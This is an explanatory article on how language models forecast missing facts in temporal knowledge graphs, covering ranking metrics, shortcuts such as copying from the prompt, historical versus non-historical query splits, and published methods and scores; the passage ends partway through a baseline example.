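# Memorisation and extrapolation when language models predict unseen relational facts

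## What it means to predict an unseen relational fact

A relational fact links two named things by a relation, as in "Stockholm is the capital of Sweden" or "Apple makes the Apple Watch". A knowledge graph is a collection of such facts in a uniform format that a computer can search. The largest hold billions of facts and support question answering, information retrieval and recommendation, but all have gaps. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) cites counts showing that over 70% of the people in Freebase, a graph widely used by researchers, have no known place of birth.

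Older programs for filling such gaps learned only from the graph itself. Researchers now also use language models, which are programs trained on large bodies of text to continue a passage. A language model's training text may describe the same people, places and events as the graph, and its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, can supply further facts. These two sources increase the number of correct answers but make them harder to interpret, because the model may have worked an answer out from other facts, stored it in training or repeated a name from the prompt. The difference matters most for facts that nobody has yet written down, where only working the answer out can help.

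### A graph of eight facts

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. A temporal knowledge graph adds a timestamp to each triple. The invented example below follows the company Tavrin Ferries over four years. Osmere, Tavrin and Kelland are towns.

| Year | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Tavrin Ferries | has chair | Ilan Brock |
| 2021 | Ilan Brock | lives in | Osmere |
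| 2021 | Tavrin Ferries | meets in | Osmere |
| 2022 | Tavrin Ferries | has chair | Mira Doss |
| 2022 | Mira Doss | lives in | Tavrin |
| 2022 | Tavrin Ferries | meets in | Tavrin |
| 2023 | Tavrin Ferries | meets in | Tavrin |
| 2024 | Kelland | licenses | Tavrin Ferries |

This graph has six entities (a company, two people and three towns) and four relations. The graphs in published experiments have the same form but are much larger. ICEWS14, a collection of political events from 2014, has about 7,000 entities and 230 relations. *RECIPE-TKG* (Akgül, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample prompt for such data, which includes an entry for 20 January 2014 with the subject Nuri al-Maliki, the relation "Consult" and the object Joseph Biden.

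Link prediction is the task of naming the missing entity in a query such as (Tavrin Ferries, meets in, ?) or (?, meets in, Tavrin). In a temporal graph, the query also carries a date. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (Ahrabian, Boxer and Pujara, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of query by the facts the model may use. For a completion query, it may use facts from before, during and after the query's date. For example, the table has no meeting for 2024, and anyone filling that gap in 2026 could also use the records for 2025. For a forecasting query, the model may use only facts with earlier dates. (Tavrin Ferries, meets in, ?, 2025) is a forecasting query for a model that has the eight facts above and nothing later.

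To test forecasts, researchers sort a graph by date, train on the oldest facts and hold back the newest. Suppose the facts they hold back here are that the company meets once in Tavrin and once in Kelland in 2025. Each test fact usually yields two queries, one with the object missing and one with the subject missing. If the test period continues into 2026, the researchers must decide what information about 2025 to give the model before it answers queries about 2026. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning* (Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues, 2023) describes two options. In the single-step setting, the model receives the true facts for 2025. In the multi-step setting, it receives its own predictions for 2025, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

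### From query to prompt

A language model takes text as input, so the query and part of the graph must be written as text. Lee and colleagues do this in three steps, and later methods have kept the general scheme.

The first step is to choose the facts. The narrowest selection includes only facts that share both the subject and the relation of the query, here the three past meetings. A wider one includes every fact with Tavrin Ferries as subject, which adds the two chairs. The widest also includes facts in which the company is the object, rewritten to make it the subject, so (Kelland, licenses, Tavrin Ferries) becomes (Tavrin Ferries, holds licence from, Kelland). The facts that end up in the prompt are called the retrieved context.

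In the second step the program writes these facts out in order of date and puts the incomplete fact at the end. With the narrowest selection, the prompt looks like this:

```
2021: [Tavrin Ferries, meets in, 0. Osmere]
2022: [Tavrin Ferries, meets in, 1. Tavrin]
2023: [Tavrin Ferries, meets in, 1. Tavrin]
2025: [Tavrin Ferries, meets in,
```

The third step turns the model's continuation into a ranking of entities. This is complicated because a language model assigns probabilities to tokens (words or fragments of words), and an entity's name may span several tokens. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by numbering the towns and using the probability of each number as an estimate for the entity it labels. Kelland has no number in this prompt because it occurs in none of these lines.

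Other methods differ mainly in how they choose the facts. *GenTKG* (2023) uses learned rules to identify which relations bear on the one in the query, then retrieves facts about the query's subject that contain those relations. This cannot retrieve (Mira Doss, lives in, Tavrin), because that fact does not mention the company. Akgül and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which looks for facts with other subjects. It gives a candidate more weight the closer it is to the query subject in the graph, the more recent it is and the more often its two entities have occurred together, but less weight if the triple recurs very often. It then samples from the candidates with the highest weights. Including Mira Doss's home town in the prompt makes a considerable difference to what the model could infer.

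### Ranks, scores and filters

The rank of the correct answer is one plus the number of entities that score higher. Hits@k is the share of test queries whose correct answer ranks in the top k, and mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all test queries, of one divided by the rank.

Suppose that the correct answers to three queries have ranks 1, 2 and 5. One is in first place, so Hits@1 is 1/3. Two are in the top three, so Hits@3 is 2/3. All are in the top ten, so Hits@10 is 1. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/5) / 3, or about 0.57. It is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Moving the second answer from rank 2 to rank 1 would add 0.17, while moving the third from rank 5 to rank 4 would add less than 0.02. Hits@k changes only when an answer moves into or out of the top k. Hits@k also depends on the number of candidates. In a graph of six entities, even a bad model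 has a Hits@10 of 1 if it ranks them all.

The rules for handling ties and missing answers need to be stated because they change the result. If a model gives all six entities the same score, the correct one has rank 1 under the most lenient rule for ties, 3.5 under the averaging rule and 6 under the strictest. As Rossi and colleagues point out, the lenient rule would make such a model look perfect. Some methods rank only some of the entities, so the correct answer may be missing from the list. *TimeTraveler* (2021), a forecasting method that searches along paths in the graph, gives a missing answer a rank equal to the number of entities in the dataset.

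A larger complication is that a query can have more than one right answer. Suppose the query is (Tavrin Ferries, meets in, ?, 2025), the test answer is Tavrin, and the model scores Osmere 0.40, Kelland 0.30 and Tavrin 0.20. Tavrin's raw rank is 3. But the company also meets in Kelland in 2025, so counting Kelland as an error penalises the model for a correct prediction. Researchers therefore remove the other valid answers from the list before they compute the rank.

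In a graph without dates, they delete every entity that would complete a triple found anywhere in the graph. This rule deletes too much when facts have dates. Osmere was a true answer in 2021, so it would be deleted too, and Tavrin would rise to rank 1 even though the model's first choice for 2025 was wrong. *xERTE* (2020) proposed a time-aware filter, which removes only the answers that are valid on the query date. This filter removes Kelland but keeps Osmere, so Tavrin has rank 2. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting with Neural ODE* (2021) makes the same case with a diplomatic example. A visit by Xi Jinping to South Korea is in the data but did not take place on 26 November 2014, so South Korea must still count as a wrong answer for that day. On the ferry query, the same list of scores gives a reciprocal rank of 0.33 without a filter, 1 with the date-blind filter and 0.5 with the time-aware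 one, so scores from papers that filter differently are not comparable.

### Four routes to one answer

Suppose the prompt contains all eight facts and a model correctly completes the query with "Tavrin". At least four different processes could have produced this answer.

One way a model can predict a missing fact is by memorisation. Suppose Tavrin Ferries is a real company and a newspaper printed the venue of its 2025 meeting. If that notice was in the training text, the model may have stored the venue in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?* (Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with *Star Wars*. A graph records that Darth Vader is the father of Leia Organa and that she is the mother of Kylo Ren. It follows from these two facts that Darth Vader is Kylo Ren's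 grandfather, but the model may instead have seen a sentence in training that says so.

A model can also memorise looser associations rather than a whole fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, consider the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host. But if her name and "United States" often occur in the same documents, it can go straight from one to the other. It can also favour "United States" because that name often follows the words "the country of", whoever the question is about.

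A second route is copying, which means choosing an entity from the prompt based on its frequency, recency or position. Tavrin is both the most frequent and the most recent meeting place in the table. A program that returned the most common or the last object of "meets in" would get this query right without any information about what a meeting is. Copying could also produce the right answer in the example Lee and colleagues use to introduce their task. Their prompt lists past Super Bowl champions by year and asks who won in 2023, and the right answer, Kansas City, is already on the list.

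The third route is through the names. "Tavrin Ferries" contains the word "Tavrin", and companies often carry the name of the town where they operate. A word shared between a question and its answer is one form of lexical overlap. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives the example of a question about who makes the Apple Watch. Names can also help without a shared word. *E-BERT* describes an imaginary quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but then answers Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The first answer may therefore also have been a guess from the name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model might complete with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. The paper also accounts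 for lucky guesses. A model that has learned only that the answer must be a town would name Tavrin one time in three.

Lexical overlap can also occur between the question and the passage that holds the answer, and its absence can be as informative as its presence. *HyperProve* (2026) discusses a question that asks when the battle at the birthplace of the performer of the album *III* began. The performer is Stanton Moore and the birthplace is New Orleans, but neither name is in the question. A search for passages that resemble the question therefore has few useful words to match, and the passage about the Battle of New Orleans becomes easy to find only once the earlier steps have supplied the city's name.

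That leaves inference, which combines other facts to reach the answer. Each fact in the chain is a hop, and the unstated link between two hops is the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues write the first hop, from the head entity to the bridge, as r₁(e₁) = e₂, and the second, from the bridge to the answer, as r₂(e₂) = e₃. Here the head entity is Tavrin Ferries, the bridge is its chair, Mira Doss, and the answer is Tavrin, where she lives. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes the bridge as both the output of the first lookup and, paired with the second relation, the input to the second lookup.

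The two hops establish only where the chair lives. To predict the meeting place, the model also needs a general rule that the company meets in its chair's home town. The table supports this rule, since the company met in Osmere in 2021, when its chair lived there, and the meetings in Tavrin under Mira Doss also fit. The rule may still fail in 2025, so this forecast is less secure than the grandfather example, where the conclusion follows from the meaning of the words. In both cases, reaching a correct answer that is neither stored nor stated is called extrapolation. A model may extrapolate without visible steps, or it may write the steps out before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought.

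All four routes lead to Tavrin, and a model could follow several of them at once, so the correct answer alone doesn't show which ones it used. Changing the graph can distinguish between them. If Mira Doss had moved to Kelland in 2024, the company's name and the record of past meetings would still favour Tavrin, but the rule about the chair's home would point to Kelland.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use simple pictures of stars and moons to illustrate the general problem. The stars and moons differ in shape, number of white pixels and position. A program could sort them by any of the three, and testing it on new pictures with the same regularities would not show which one it used. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a test without the inference that the test's designers want to measure. Yang and colleagues use a narrower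 criterion for their questions, under which a model has a chance of using a shortcut whenever part of the question is enough to get the answer. What counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. A program that repeats last time's venue is unobjectionable to someone who only wants to know where to book a hotel for the 2025 meeting, but it is a problem when the program's score is used as evidence that it can infer.

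### Senses of "unseen"

Researchers call a fact unseen in at least four senses, and a fact can be unseen in one of them and seen in another.

In link prediction, "unseen" usually means absent from the training graph. This definition is enough for a program that learns only from the graph, since it has no other source for the answer, but not for a language model, as the *Star Wars* example shows. In a temporal graph, even for the older programs, a test fact can differ little from the training facts. The 2025 meeting in Tavrin is a new fact, but only its date distinguishes it from the meetings of 2022 and 2023.

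In a stricter sense, a fact is unseen if it is absent from the pre-training text, which is the general text a language model trains on first. Outsiders can seldom check this because developers rarely give access to the text. Yang and colleagues approximate the check with a substitute collection of about 4.8 billion documents, keeping only questions whose head entity and answer never appear in the same document. They do not try to exclude the individual hops, because a model must have met each fact to combine them from memory. The test is informative if the model has not met the combination.

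In forecasting, "unseen" also means later than the training data. Ahrabian and colleagues require everything a forecaster learned from to be older than every test item. A language model whose training text runs to 2026 does not meet that condition for the ferry query, even if its prompt stops at 2024. For a model whose training text ends in 2024, the same query is a real forecast, or nearly so, since the company may have announced the venue a year ahead. An event's date is therefore an imperfect guide to when text about it first appeared. Such leaks are one form of contamination, which is the presence of test facts or test items in a model's training data.

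Finally, a fact or its answer may be absent from the prompt. Akgül and colleagues call a query historical if its correct answer appears in the retrieved context and non-historical if it does not. The distinction matters because the methods they examined did far worse on non-historical queries. *A Multi-Expert Structural-Semantic Hybrid Framework for Unveiling Historical Patterns* (2025) instead calls an event historical if the same subject, relation and object occurred together at some earlier time, whether or not the prompt includes that occurrence.

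A query can be historical under either definition and non-historical under the other. The company had never met in Kelland before 2025, so its meeting there that year is non-historical in the rival sense. If the prompt includes the 2024 licence, however, Kelland is in the retrieved context and the query is historical in Akgül and colleagues' sense. The 2025 meeting in Tavrin repeats an earlier fact, so it is historical in the rival sense, but it would be non-historical in theirs if the prompt held only the licence. The advantage of their definition is that the model cannot have copied a correct answer to a non-historical query from the prompt. It may still have recalled the answer, guessed it from the name or inferred it.

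## Test scores split by whether the answer is in the retrieved context

Published forecasting scores usually average over historical queries, whose correct answer is in the prompt, and non-historical ones, whose answer is not. Akgül and colleagues separated the two for Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. They tested it on ICEWS14 with and without fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Without fine-tuning, the model just continued a prompt of past facts. In both set-ups, Hits@10 was between 80 and 83% on historical queries and below 5% on non-historical ones.

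Hits@10 also rose with prompt length, from below 0.3 when the prompt held one past fact to above 0.5 when it held 20 to 50. This trend is hard to interpret on its own, because each added fact gives the model more evidence but also makes the prompt more likely to contain the answer.

The paper also measures how far the correct answers lie from the query's subject in the graph. Over 25% of the answers were more than one hop away, and no chain of facts connected the subject to another 4%. Retrieval that collects only facts about the subject cannot put these answers in the prompt, however many facts it collects.

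### The arithmetic of mixed scores

An overall Hits@10 is a weighted average of the scores on the two kinds of query. If p is the share of historical queries, then:

```
overall = p × historical score + (1 − p) × non-historical score
```

The figures in the next three paragraphs are calculations from this formula, not results that Akgül and colleagues report. The fine-tuned model's overall Hits@10 was about 0.53. If the historical score is 0.82 and the non-historical score is 0.05, p is (0.53 − 0.05) / (0.82 − 0.05), or about 62%. Historical queries would then account for about 0.51 of the 0.53, nearly all of the model's correct answers. Other values within the reported ranges give a p of up to 66%.

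The same model would get very different scores on tests with a different mix:

| Share of historical queries | From historical queries | From non-historical queries | Overall Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.738 | 0.005 | 0.74 |
| 62% | 0.508 | 0.019 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.246 | 0.035 | 0.28 |

This assumes that the two component scores stay the same when the mix changes, which may not be exactly true. Even so, a large difference between a model's scores on two benchmarks may mean only that one benchmark contains more repeated facts.

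The mix can also change within a single benchmark, because p depends on what the retrieval program selects. If a better program put the correct answer in the prompt for ten more queries in every hundred, Hits@10 would rise by 0.1 × (0.82 − 0.05), or almost 0.08, with no change to the model.

### How much fine-tuning added

*GenTKG* had reported a large advantage for fine-tuning over prompting, with a Hits@1 of 0.369 against 0.258 on ICEWS14. But the two figures came from different retrieval methods and different evaluation code. The code matters because a language model produces free text, from which a program must extract an entity's name before it can mark the answer. *GenTKG*'s program converted names to a standard form and filtered the output, while the prompting baseline had a more basic one. Akgül and colleagues reran the comparison and changed one thing at a time:

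| Set-up | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, basic evaluation code (as *GenTKG* reported it) | 0.258 | 0.510 |
| Prompting, *GenTKG*'s evaluation code | 0.344 | 0.523 |
| The same, with *GenTKG*'s retrieval | 0.351 | 0.527 |
| The same, with fine-tuning | 0.364 | 0.532 |

The evaluation code accounts for 8.6 of the 10.6 points gained in Hits@1, and fine-tuning accounts for 1.3. The top row is a published figure and the others are new runs, so some of the 8.6 points could come from other differences between the two laboratories' set-ups. The comparison between the last two rows avoids this problem because both are new runs.

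Fine-tuning can help much more on other datasets. Chang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Temporal Event Forecasting*, turned forecasts of Middle East events into six-option multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Vicuna-7b, which is the same size as Llama-2-7B, from 0.20 to 0.53. Guessing would give 0.17, so the model could barely do the task in this form without fine-tuning, and some of the improvement may come from learning the format. On ICEWS14 the model was already competent before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had less to add.

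### Multi-hop retrieval, contrastive training and a filter

Akgül and colleagues then propose a remedy, RECIPE-TKG, which changes the retrieval, the training and the selection of answers.

The retrieval program uses *GenTKG*'s rules to fill as many of the prompt's 50 places for facts as it can. If M places are left, it fills them by a weighted random draw from the 10 × M highest-weighted facts about other subjects. Distance from the query's subject affects a fact's weight most, because the distance factor multiplies the rest of the weight. In the ferry graph, both entities in (Mira Doss, lives in, Tavrin) are one hop from Tavrin Ferries, so the fact gets a distance factor of about 0.55 under the paper's default setting. A fact whose entities are two and three hops away would get 0.09, and a fact with an entity that no chain connects to the subject would get zero.

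The training step is called contrastive fine-tuning. GPT-4o, a larger language model, first sorts the relations in the dataset into positive ones such as giving aid, negative ones such as using violence, and neutral ones. Each entity in the retrieved facts then serves in turn as an anchor. Its neighbours through positive relations should end up close to it in the model's internal representation, and its neighbours through negative relations should end up far away. Training concentrates on the worst cases, the farthest positive neighbour and the nearest negative one, by minimising this quantity:

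```
max(0, distance² to farthest positive − distance² to nearest negative + 1)
```

If the squared distance is 3.0 to the positive neighbour and 2.5 to the negative one, the penalty is 1.5. The penalty falls to zero once the negative neighbour's squared distance exceeds the positive one's by at least 1. It has a weight of 20% in the training objective, and ordinary next-token prediction has the other 80%. The saying "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" inspired the paper.

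After training, the filter checks the model's answers. It accepts any answer that appears in the retrieved context. It accepts any other answer only if a separate program, which compares texts by meaning, rates it as similar enough to the prompt. If an answer fails, the model gets one more attempt. If that fails too, the filter replaces the answer with the entity in the context that has the highest value of 0.6 × frequency + 0.4 × recency. This last step is pure copying, since the formula ignores what the facts mean. On the ferry query about the 2025 meeting, it would favour Tavrin.

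The full method reached a Hits@10 of 0.651 on ICEWS14, against 0.532 for fine-tuning with *GenTKG*'s retrieval. On ICEWS18, a larger collection of the same kind, it reached 0.516 against 0.395. The ablations, which are tests with parts of the method removed, show where the improvement on ICEWS14 comes from:

| Retrieval | Training | Filter | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GenTKG*'s | none | no | 0.351 | 0.527 |
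| Multi-hop | none | no | 0.364 | 0.572 |
| Multi-hop | ordinary | no | 0.389 | 0.582 |
| Multi-hop | contrastive | no | 0.392 | 0.580 |
| Multi-hop | no contrastive training | yes | 0.364 | 0.643 |
| Multi-hop | contrastive | yes | 0.393 | 0.651 |

The filter has the largest effect on Hits@10, which it raises from 0.580 to 0.651. It leaves Hits@1 almost unchanged, so it mostly improves the lower places in the list of ten answers. It adds the same 7.1 points for a model without contrastive training. Multi-hop retrieval adds 4.5 points. Contrastive training scores almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning, even though the paper uses 6,024 training examples for its own method and 1,024 for standard fine-tuning.

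### Extrapolation or more answers in the prompt

These gains could mean that the model had become better at inferring answers absent from the prompt, or that more answers were now in the prompt for it to choose from. The obvious way to check is to compare Hits@10 on non-historical queries before and after the remedy. It was below 5% before, but neither the paper's main text nor its appendices give the figure after.

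RECIPE-TKG had a Hits@10 above 60% on queries with little history, meaning at most two retrieved facts. Akgül and colleagues conclude that earlier methods failed on such queries because their retrieval was shallow, not because the queries were hard. That is reasonable as a conclusion about retrieval, but RECIPE-TKG fills the empty places in the prompt with facts from further away, and the answer may be in one of them. By the arithmetic above, having the correct answer in the prompt for about six more queries in every hundred would account for the whole 4.5-point gain from multi-hop retrieval.

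The appendix on the filter gives more direct evidence. When the model answered with an entity from outside the context, it was right only 1.5% of the time. In 9.1% of all predictions, it chose an outside entity even though the context contained the correct answer. Replacing outside answers with names from the context therefore rarely loses a correct answer and sometimes corrects a wrong one.

Akgül and colleagues also tried the filter at its strictest setting, where it always falls back on the context. They report that this "slightly increases accuracy", although the same passage puts the peak of Hits@10 at a more lenient setting. At the strictest setting, the method could hardly ever answer a non-historical query correctly, because it would reject the correct answer. If it still scores about as well as it does at the recommended setting, then correct answers from outside the context contribute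 little to the recommended version's score.

A model may infer the correct answer to a historical query rather than copy it. Suppose Tavrin Ferries had never met in Tavrin, and the prompt included the fact that its chair lives there. The query would count as historical because "Tavrin" would be in the context, but a model might still have to connect the company, its chair and her home to choose that answer. Multi-hop retrieval makes such cases more common, and the split does not separate copying from inference in them.

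The paper's other argument for better generalisation is that the contrastively trained model's wrong answers are closer in meaning to the right ones when the history is short. In one example, the correct answer, "High Ranking Military Personnel (Nigeria)", was not in the context, and none of the four models compared had it in their top ten. The two versions of RECIPE-TKG offered near misses, including "Military (Nigeria)" and "Defense Personnel (Nigeria)", while *GenTKG*'s list included "Nigeria" several times. The near misses are more sensible guesses and might be useful to someone using the forecasts. They also share words with the correct answer, which probably raises their score in a comparison based on text similarity.

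### Chain-of-history prompting

Other researchers had already extended the prompt beyond facts about the subject. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-History Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting*, motivate their method with a query about whom Germany will support. The facts about Germany mention Denmark and Russia, so a prompt containing only these facts lacks the correct answer, Ukraine. Adding a fact that links Russia to Ukraine through a war completes the chain from Germany to Russia to Ukraine.

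When all such facts were added, accuracy fell steeply once the history passed a certain length, so Xia and colleagues split the task between two prompts. In the first, they give the model, Mixtral-8x7B, 100 facts about the subject and ask for the 30 that matter most. The program then links each selected fact to further facts about its object. In the second prompt, they give the model the resulting chains and ask for a ranked list of answers.

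On ICEWS14 this raised Hits@10 from 47.7%, for a model that saw only facts about the subject, to 51.2%. Hits@10 was 50.1% when the program used the 30 most recent facts instead of the model's selection, and 50.0% when the model selected the facts but the program added no second hop. In one of the paper's worked examples, the question is whom Myanmar's military will express an intent to meet, and the answer is Thailand. One chain in the prompt runs from the military to Myanmar and then to a visit to Thailand, but the language model still had to rank Thailand above the many other names in the prompt. It ranked Thailand first, while a graph-based model ranked it fifth.

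A similarly named paper, *Chain of History* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024), fine-tunes Llama-2-7B instead. Its prompts begin with facts that match the query's subject and relation, then fill any remaining space with other facts about the subject, followed by facts that share only the relation. These extra facts raised Hits@1 on ICEWS14 from 0.325 to 0.339. Luo and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a query about whom a British economist will criticise. Given only the one matching fact, which named Silvio Berlusconi, the model wrongly answered Afghanistan. With the extra facts, which included several statements the economist directed at the United Kingdom, it correctly answered "United Kingdom". The extra facts clearly helped here by putting the answer in the prompt. The same words were already in the subject's label, "Economist (United Kingdom)", but the label alone had not been enough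 for the model to answer correctly.

### Graph models built around the split

Researchers distinguished between old and new answers before they used language models for forecasting. CyGNet, a graph-based system from 2021, has one component that copies entities from the past and another that generates answers more freely. The survey *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (2025) describes it as using repetitive patterns to find frequent entities. In a comparison in *Complex Evolutional Pattern Learning for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2022), CyGNet reached a Hits@10 of 53.6% on ICEWS14, 2.6 points behind xERTE, which searches the graph around the query. The gap was much larger on WIKI, a graph drawn from Wikidata, where CyGNet scored 41.9% and xERTE scored 79.0%.

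Xu, Ou and colleagues (2023) developed CENET in response to this dependence on repetition. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Historical Contrastive Learning* reports that about 40% of the events in ICEWS data have never occurred before. It calls an entity historical if it has already been the object of the same subject and relation. CENET gives every entity two scores, each starting from a learned measure of how well the entity fits the query. It raises the first score by a constant for historical entities and lowers it by the same amount for the rest, then does the reverse for the second score. Finally, it converts each list of scores to probabilities and averages the two.

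Suppose the learned scores for the three ferry towns in the 2025 meeting are 1 for Tavrin, 0 for Osmere and 1 for Kelland, and the constant is 2. The list that favours history then has scores of 3, 2 and −1, and the other list has −1, −2 and 3. Converting each list to probabilities and averaging them gives about 0.37 for Tavrin, 0.14 for Osmere and 0.49 for Kelland. Kelland leads because it is the only new town, while Tavrin and Osmere share the probability that goes to the old ones.

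CENET therefore also has a classifier that predicts whether the answer is historical. If it predicts a historical answer for the ferry query, the system removes Kelland and Tavrin ranks first. This is risky because the company also meets in Kelland in 2025, and a wrong classification eliminates a correct answer. Xu and colleagues also offer a version that lowers the probability of the disfavoured group without removing it. The classifier helps less with new events than with old ones, because a prediction of "new" leaves most of the roughly 7,000 entities in ICEWS14 as candidates, while "historical" may leave only a handful.

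Researchers continue to build on this distinction. *CID-TKG* (2026) computes one representation of a query from a graph of stable historical patterns and another from a graph of changing ones, and trains the two to be consistent. *A Multi-Expert Structural-Semantic Hybrid Framework for Unveiling Historical Patterns* introduces MESH, which combines a graph model with representations from Llama-2-7B. MESH has separate components for repeated and new events and learns how much weight to give each, whereas CENET's classifier chooses one or the other.

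The MESH paper also contains a second set of split results on ICEWS14. Here "historical" again means that the same triple has occurred before, which is true of 41.6% of the test events:

| System | Type | Hits@10, historical | Hits@10, non-historical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | language model | 82.7% | 0.1% |
| *GenTKG* | fine-tuned language model | 86.8% | 22.8% |
| CENET | graph model | 86.8% | 30.3% |
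| RE-GCN | graph model | 87.1% | 43.3% |
| MESH | combination | 91.8% | 44.1% |

All five systems did well on repeated events, but their scores differed widely on new ones. RE-GCN, which updates its representation of each entity as events unfold, did much better than CENET on new events, although RE-GCN has no special mechanism for them. MESH improved on RE-GCN by less than one point on new events and almost five on repeated ones, so the language model's representations helped mainly on repeated events.

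The scores for prompting, *GenTKG* and CENET need caution because they don't match the overall Hits@10 that the paper reports elsewhere. Averaging a system's two scores, weighted by the share of each kind of event, should give the overall figure. It does for RE-GCN (61.5% calculated, 61.4% reported) and roughly for MESH. For prompting, the calculated figure is 34.5% and the reported one is 45.6%. For *GenTKG* and CENET, the two figures differ by more than four percentage points. The split and overall scores for these three systems probably come from different runs or settings.

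### Other explanations for the gap

Akgül and colleagues attribute the gap between 80% and 5% to "a reliance on lexical overlap or memorized associations". Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, because they sorted existing queries into two groups and compared the scores without changing the words that a question shares with its answer or what the model could have memorised. The two groups may differ in other ways that affect the score.

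Non-historical queries may be harder than historical ones for any forecasting method. For example, a president's tenth meeting with the same minister is easier to foresee than a first meeting with someone who took office last week. Some non-historical events may be impossible to predict from the graph, and the 4% of answers that no chain reaches are obvious candidates. Without an estimate of the best achievable score on non-historical queries, we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the model.

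RE-GCN's 43% on new events suggests that the best achievable score is well above 5%, but the two definitions make the comparison difficult. Many events that are new as triples have an answer that already appears in the prompt under another relation. This is true of roughly 20 to 25 in every hundred test queries, the difference between the 62 to 66% that are historical by Akgül and colleagues' definition and the 41.6% that are historical by the other. Out of every hundred queries, RE-GCN correctly answered about 25 that were new events. Unless it was right about nearly all the easier events, whose answers were in Llama-2's prompt, it must also have predicted some answers that were not there.

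The format of the answer could also contribute. A graph model ranks a fixed list of entities, so every correct answer is available to it. A language model has to write the name in the dataset's own form, such as "High_Ranking_Military_Personnel_(Nigeria)". The prompt contains that exact form only for historical queries, so the model has to guess it for non-historical ones. In the numbered prompts of the earlier in-context forecasting study by Lee and colleagues, an entity missing from the prompt has no number and cannot be chosen. The 0.1% for prompting in the MESH paper's table may reflect the answer format as much as any failure to infer.

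Chang and colleagues came closer to an experiment by keeping the questions the same and changing the wrong options. GPT-3.5, with a history retrieved for each query, chose correctly 64% of the time when the wrong options were random entities from the dataset. Its accuracy fell to 35% when they came from the recent history of the same events. With no history in the prompt, it was 27%. One would expect the drop from 64% to 35% if the model often picks an option because it appears in the history, since the wrong options now appear there too. But random options are also easier to reject on general grounds, as a Middle Eastern conflict is unlikely to involve an entity from an unrelated story. RE-GCN's accuracy also fell, from 54% to 39%, so part of the drop reflects harder options. GPT-3.5's drop was about twice as large as RE-GCN's.

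A more decisive experiment would use the same queries in both conditions and vary only whether the prompt includes the facts that name the answer. The queries would then be equally difficult, so any change in accuracy would be due to the presence of the answer.

### Newer models

Llama-2-7B is far weaker than current models, so its score on non-historical queries is weak evidence of how they would perform. Researchers have tried somewhat newer or larger models, but overall scores changed little. With RECIPE-TKG, Llama-3-8B had a Hits@10 of 0.658, compared with 0.651 for Llama-2-7B, and a lower Hits@1. Luo and colleagues found almost the same Hits@1 on ICEWS14 for fine-tuned models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by current standards, and none is a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

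A brief search found no split results for 2026 models. The closest evidence is from Ahrabian and colleagues, who tested nine language models in January 2026, including some that write out a chain of thought. The models generally improved when the history was limited to facts about the entities in the query, which put more relevant facts in the prompt. This fits the pattern for Llama-2, but it doesn't show how these models perform when the answer is absent. Work on retrieval continues in *Temporal Evidence-Parameter Co-Alignment for LLM Reasoning over Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, 2026), which proposes selecting chains of facts in a consistent time order and adjusting the model's fine-tuned weights to the date of the query.

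For newer models, a high score on non-historical queries would also be harder to interpret. ICEWS14 covers events of 2014, which any current model may have read about in training. *Bridging Graph Structure and Knowledge-Guided Editing for Interpretable Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 had a Hits@10 of 21% on ICEWS14 when the queries gave the real dates. The paper takes this low score as a sign that the model does not simply look up past events. But 21% is more than four times Llama-2's score on non-historical queries, and some of DeepSeek-V3's correct answers could have come from memory. A new model that reached 20% on non-historical queries from 2014 might therefore be recalling the events, and only queries about events after its training would distinguish recall from inference.

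## What simple repetition and reversal rules score on the same benchmarks

Besides splitting the queries, researchers can investigate what an average score consists of by running a very simple rule, called a baseline, on the same test. A rule such as "repeat last year's answer" cannot combine two facts or predict anything new, so its score shows how far a system can get without inference. If the rule answers 38% of the queries correctly and a trained model answers 40%, the model may still infer, but its score is no evidence that it does. If the model answers 60%, it must have got some queries right that the rule got wrong, although it may have used a different shortcut.

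### A rule for repeated facts

Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024), in *History Repeats Itself*, built a baseline for forecasting on the assumption that what happened before will happen again. They illustrate it with a slightly simplified list of the clubs of the footballer Marta from 2001 to 2009, which they number as years 1 to 9:

| Years | Club |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Vasco da Gama |
| 3–4 | Santa Cruz |
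| 5–8 | Umeå IK |
| 9 | Los Angeles Sol |

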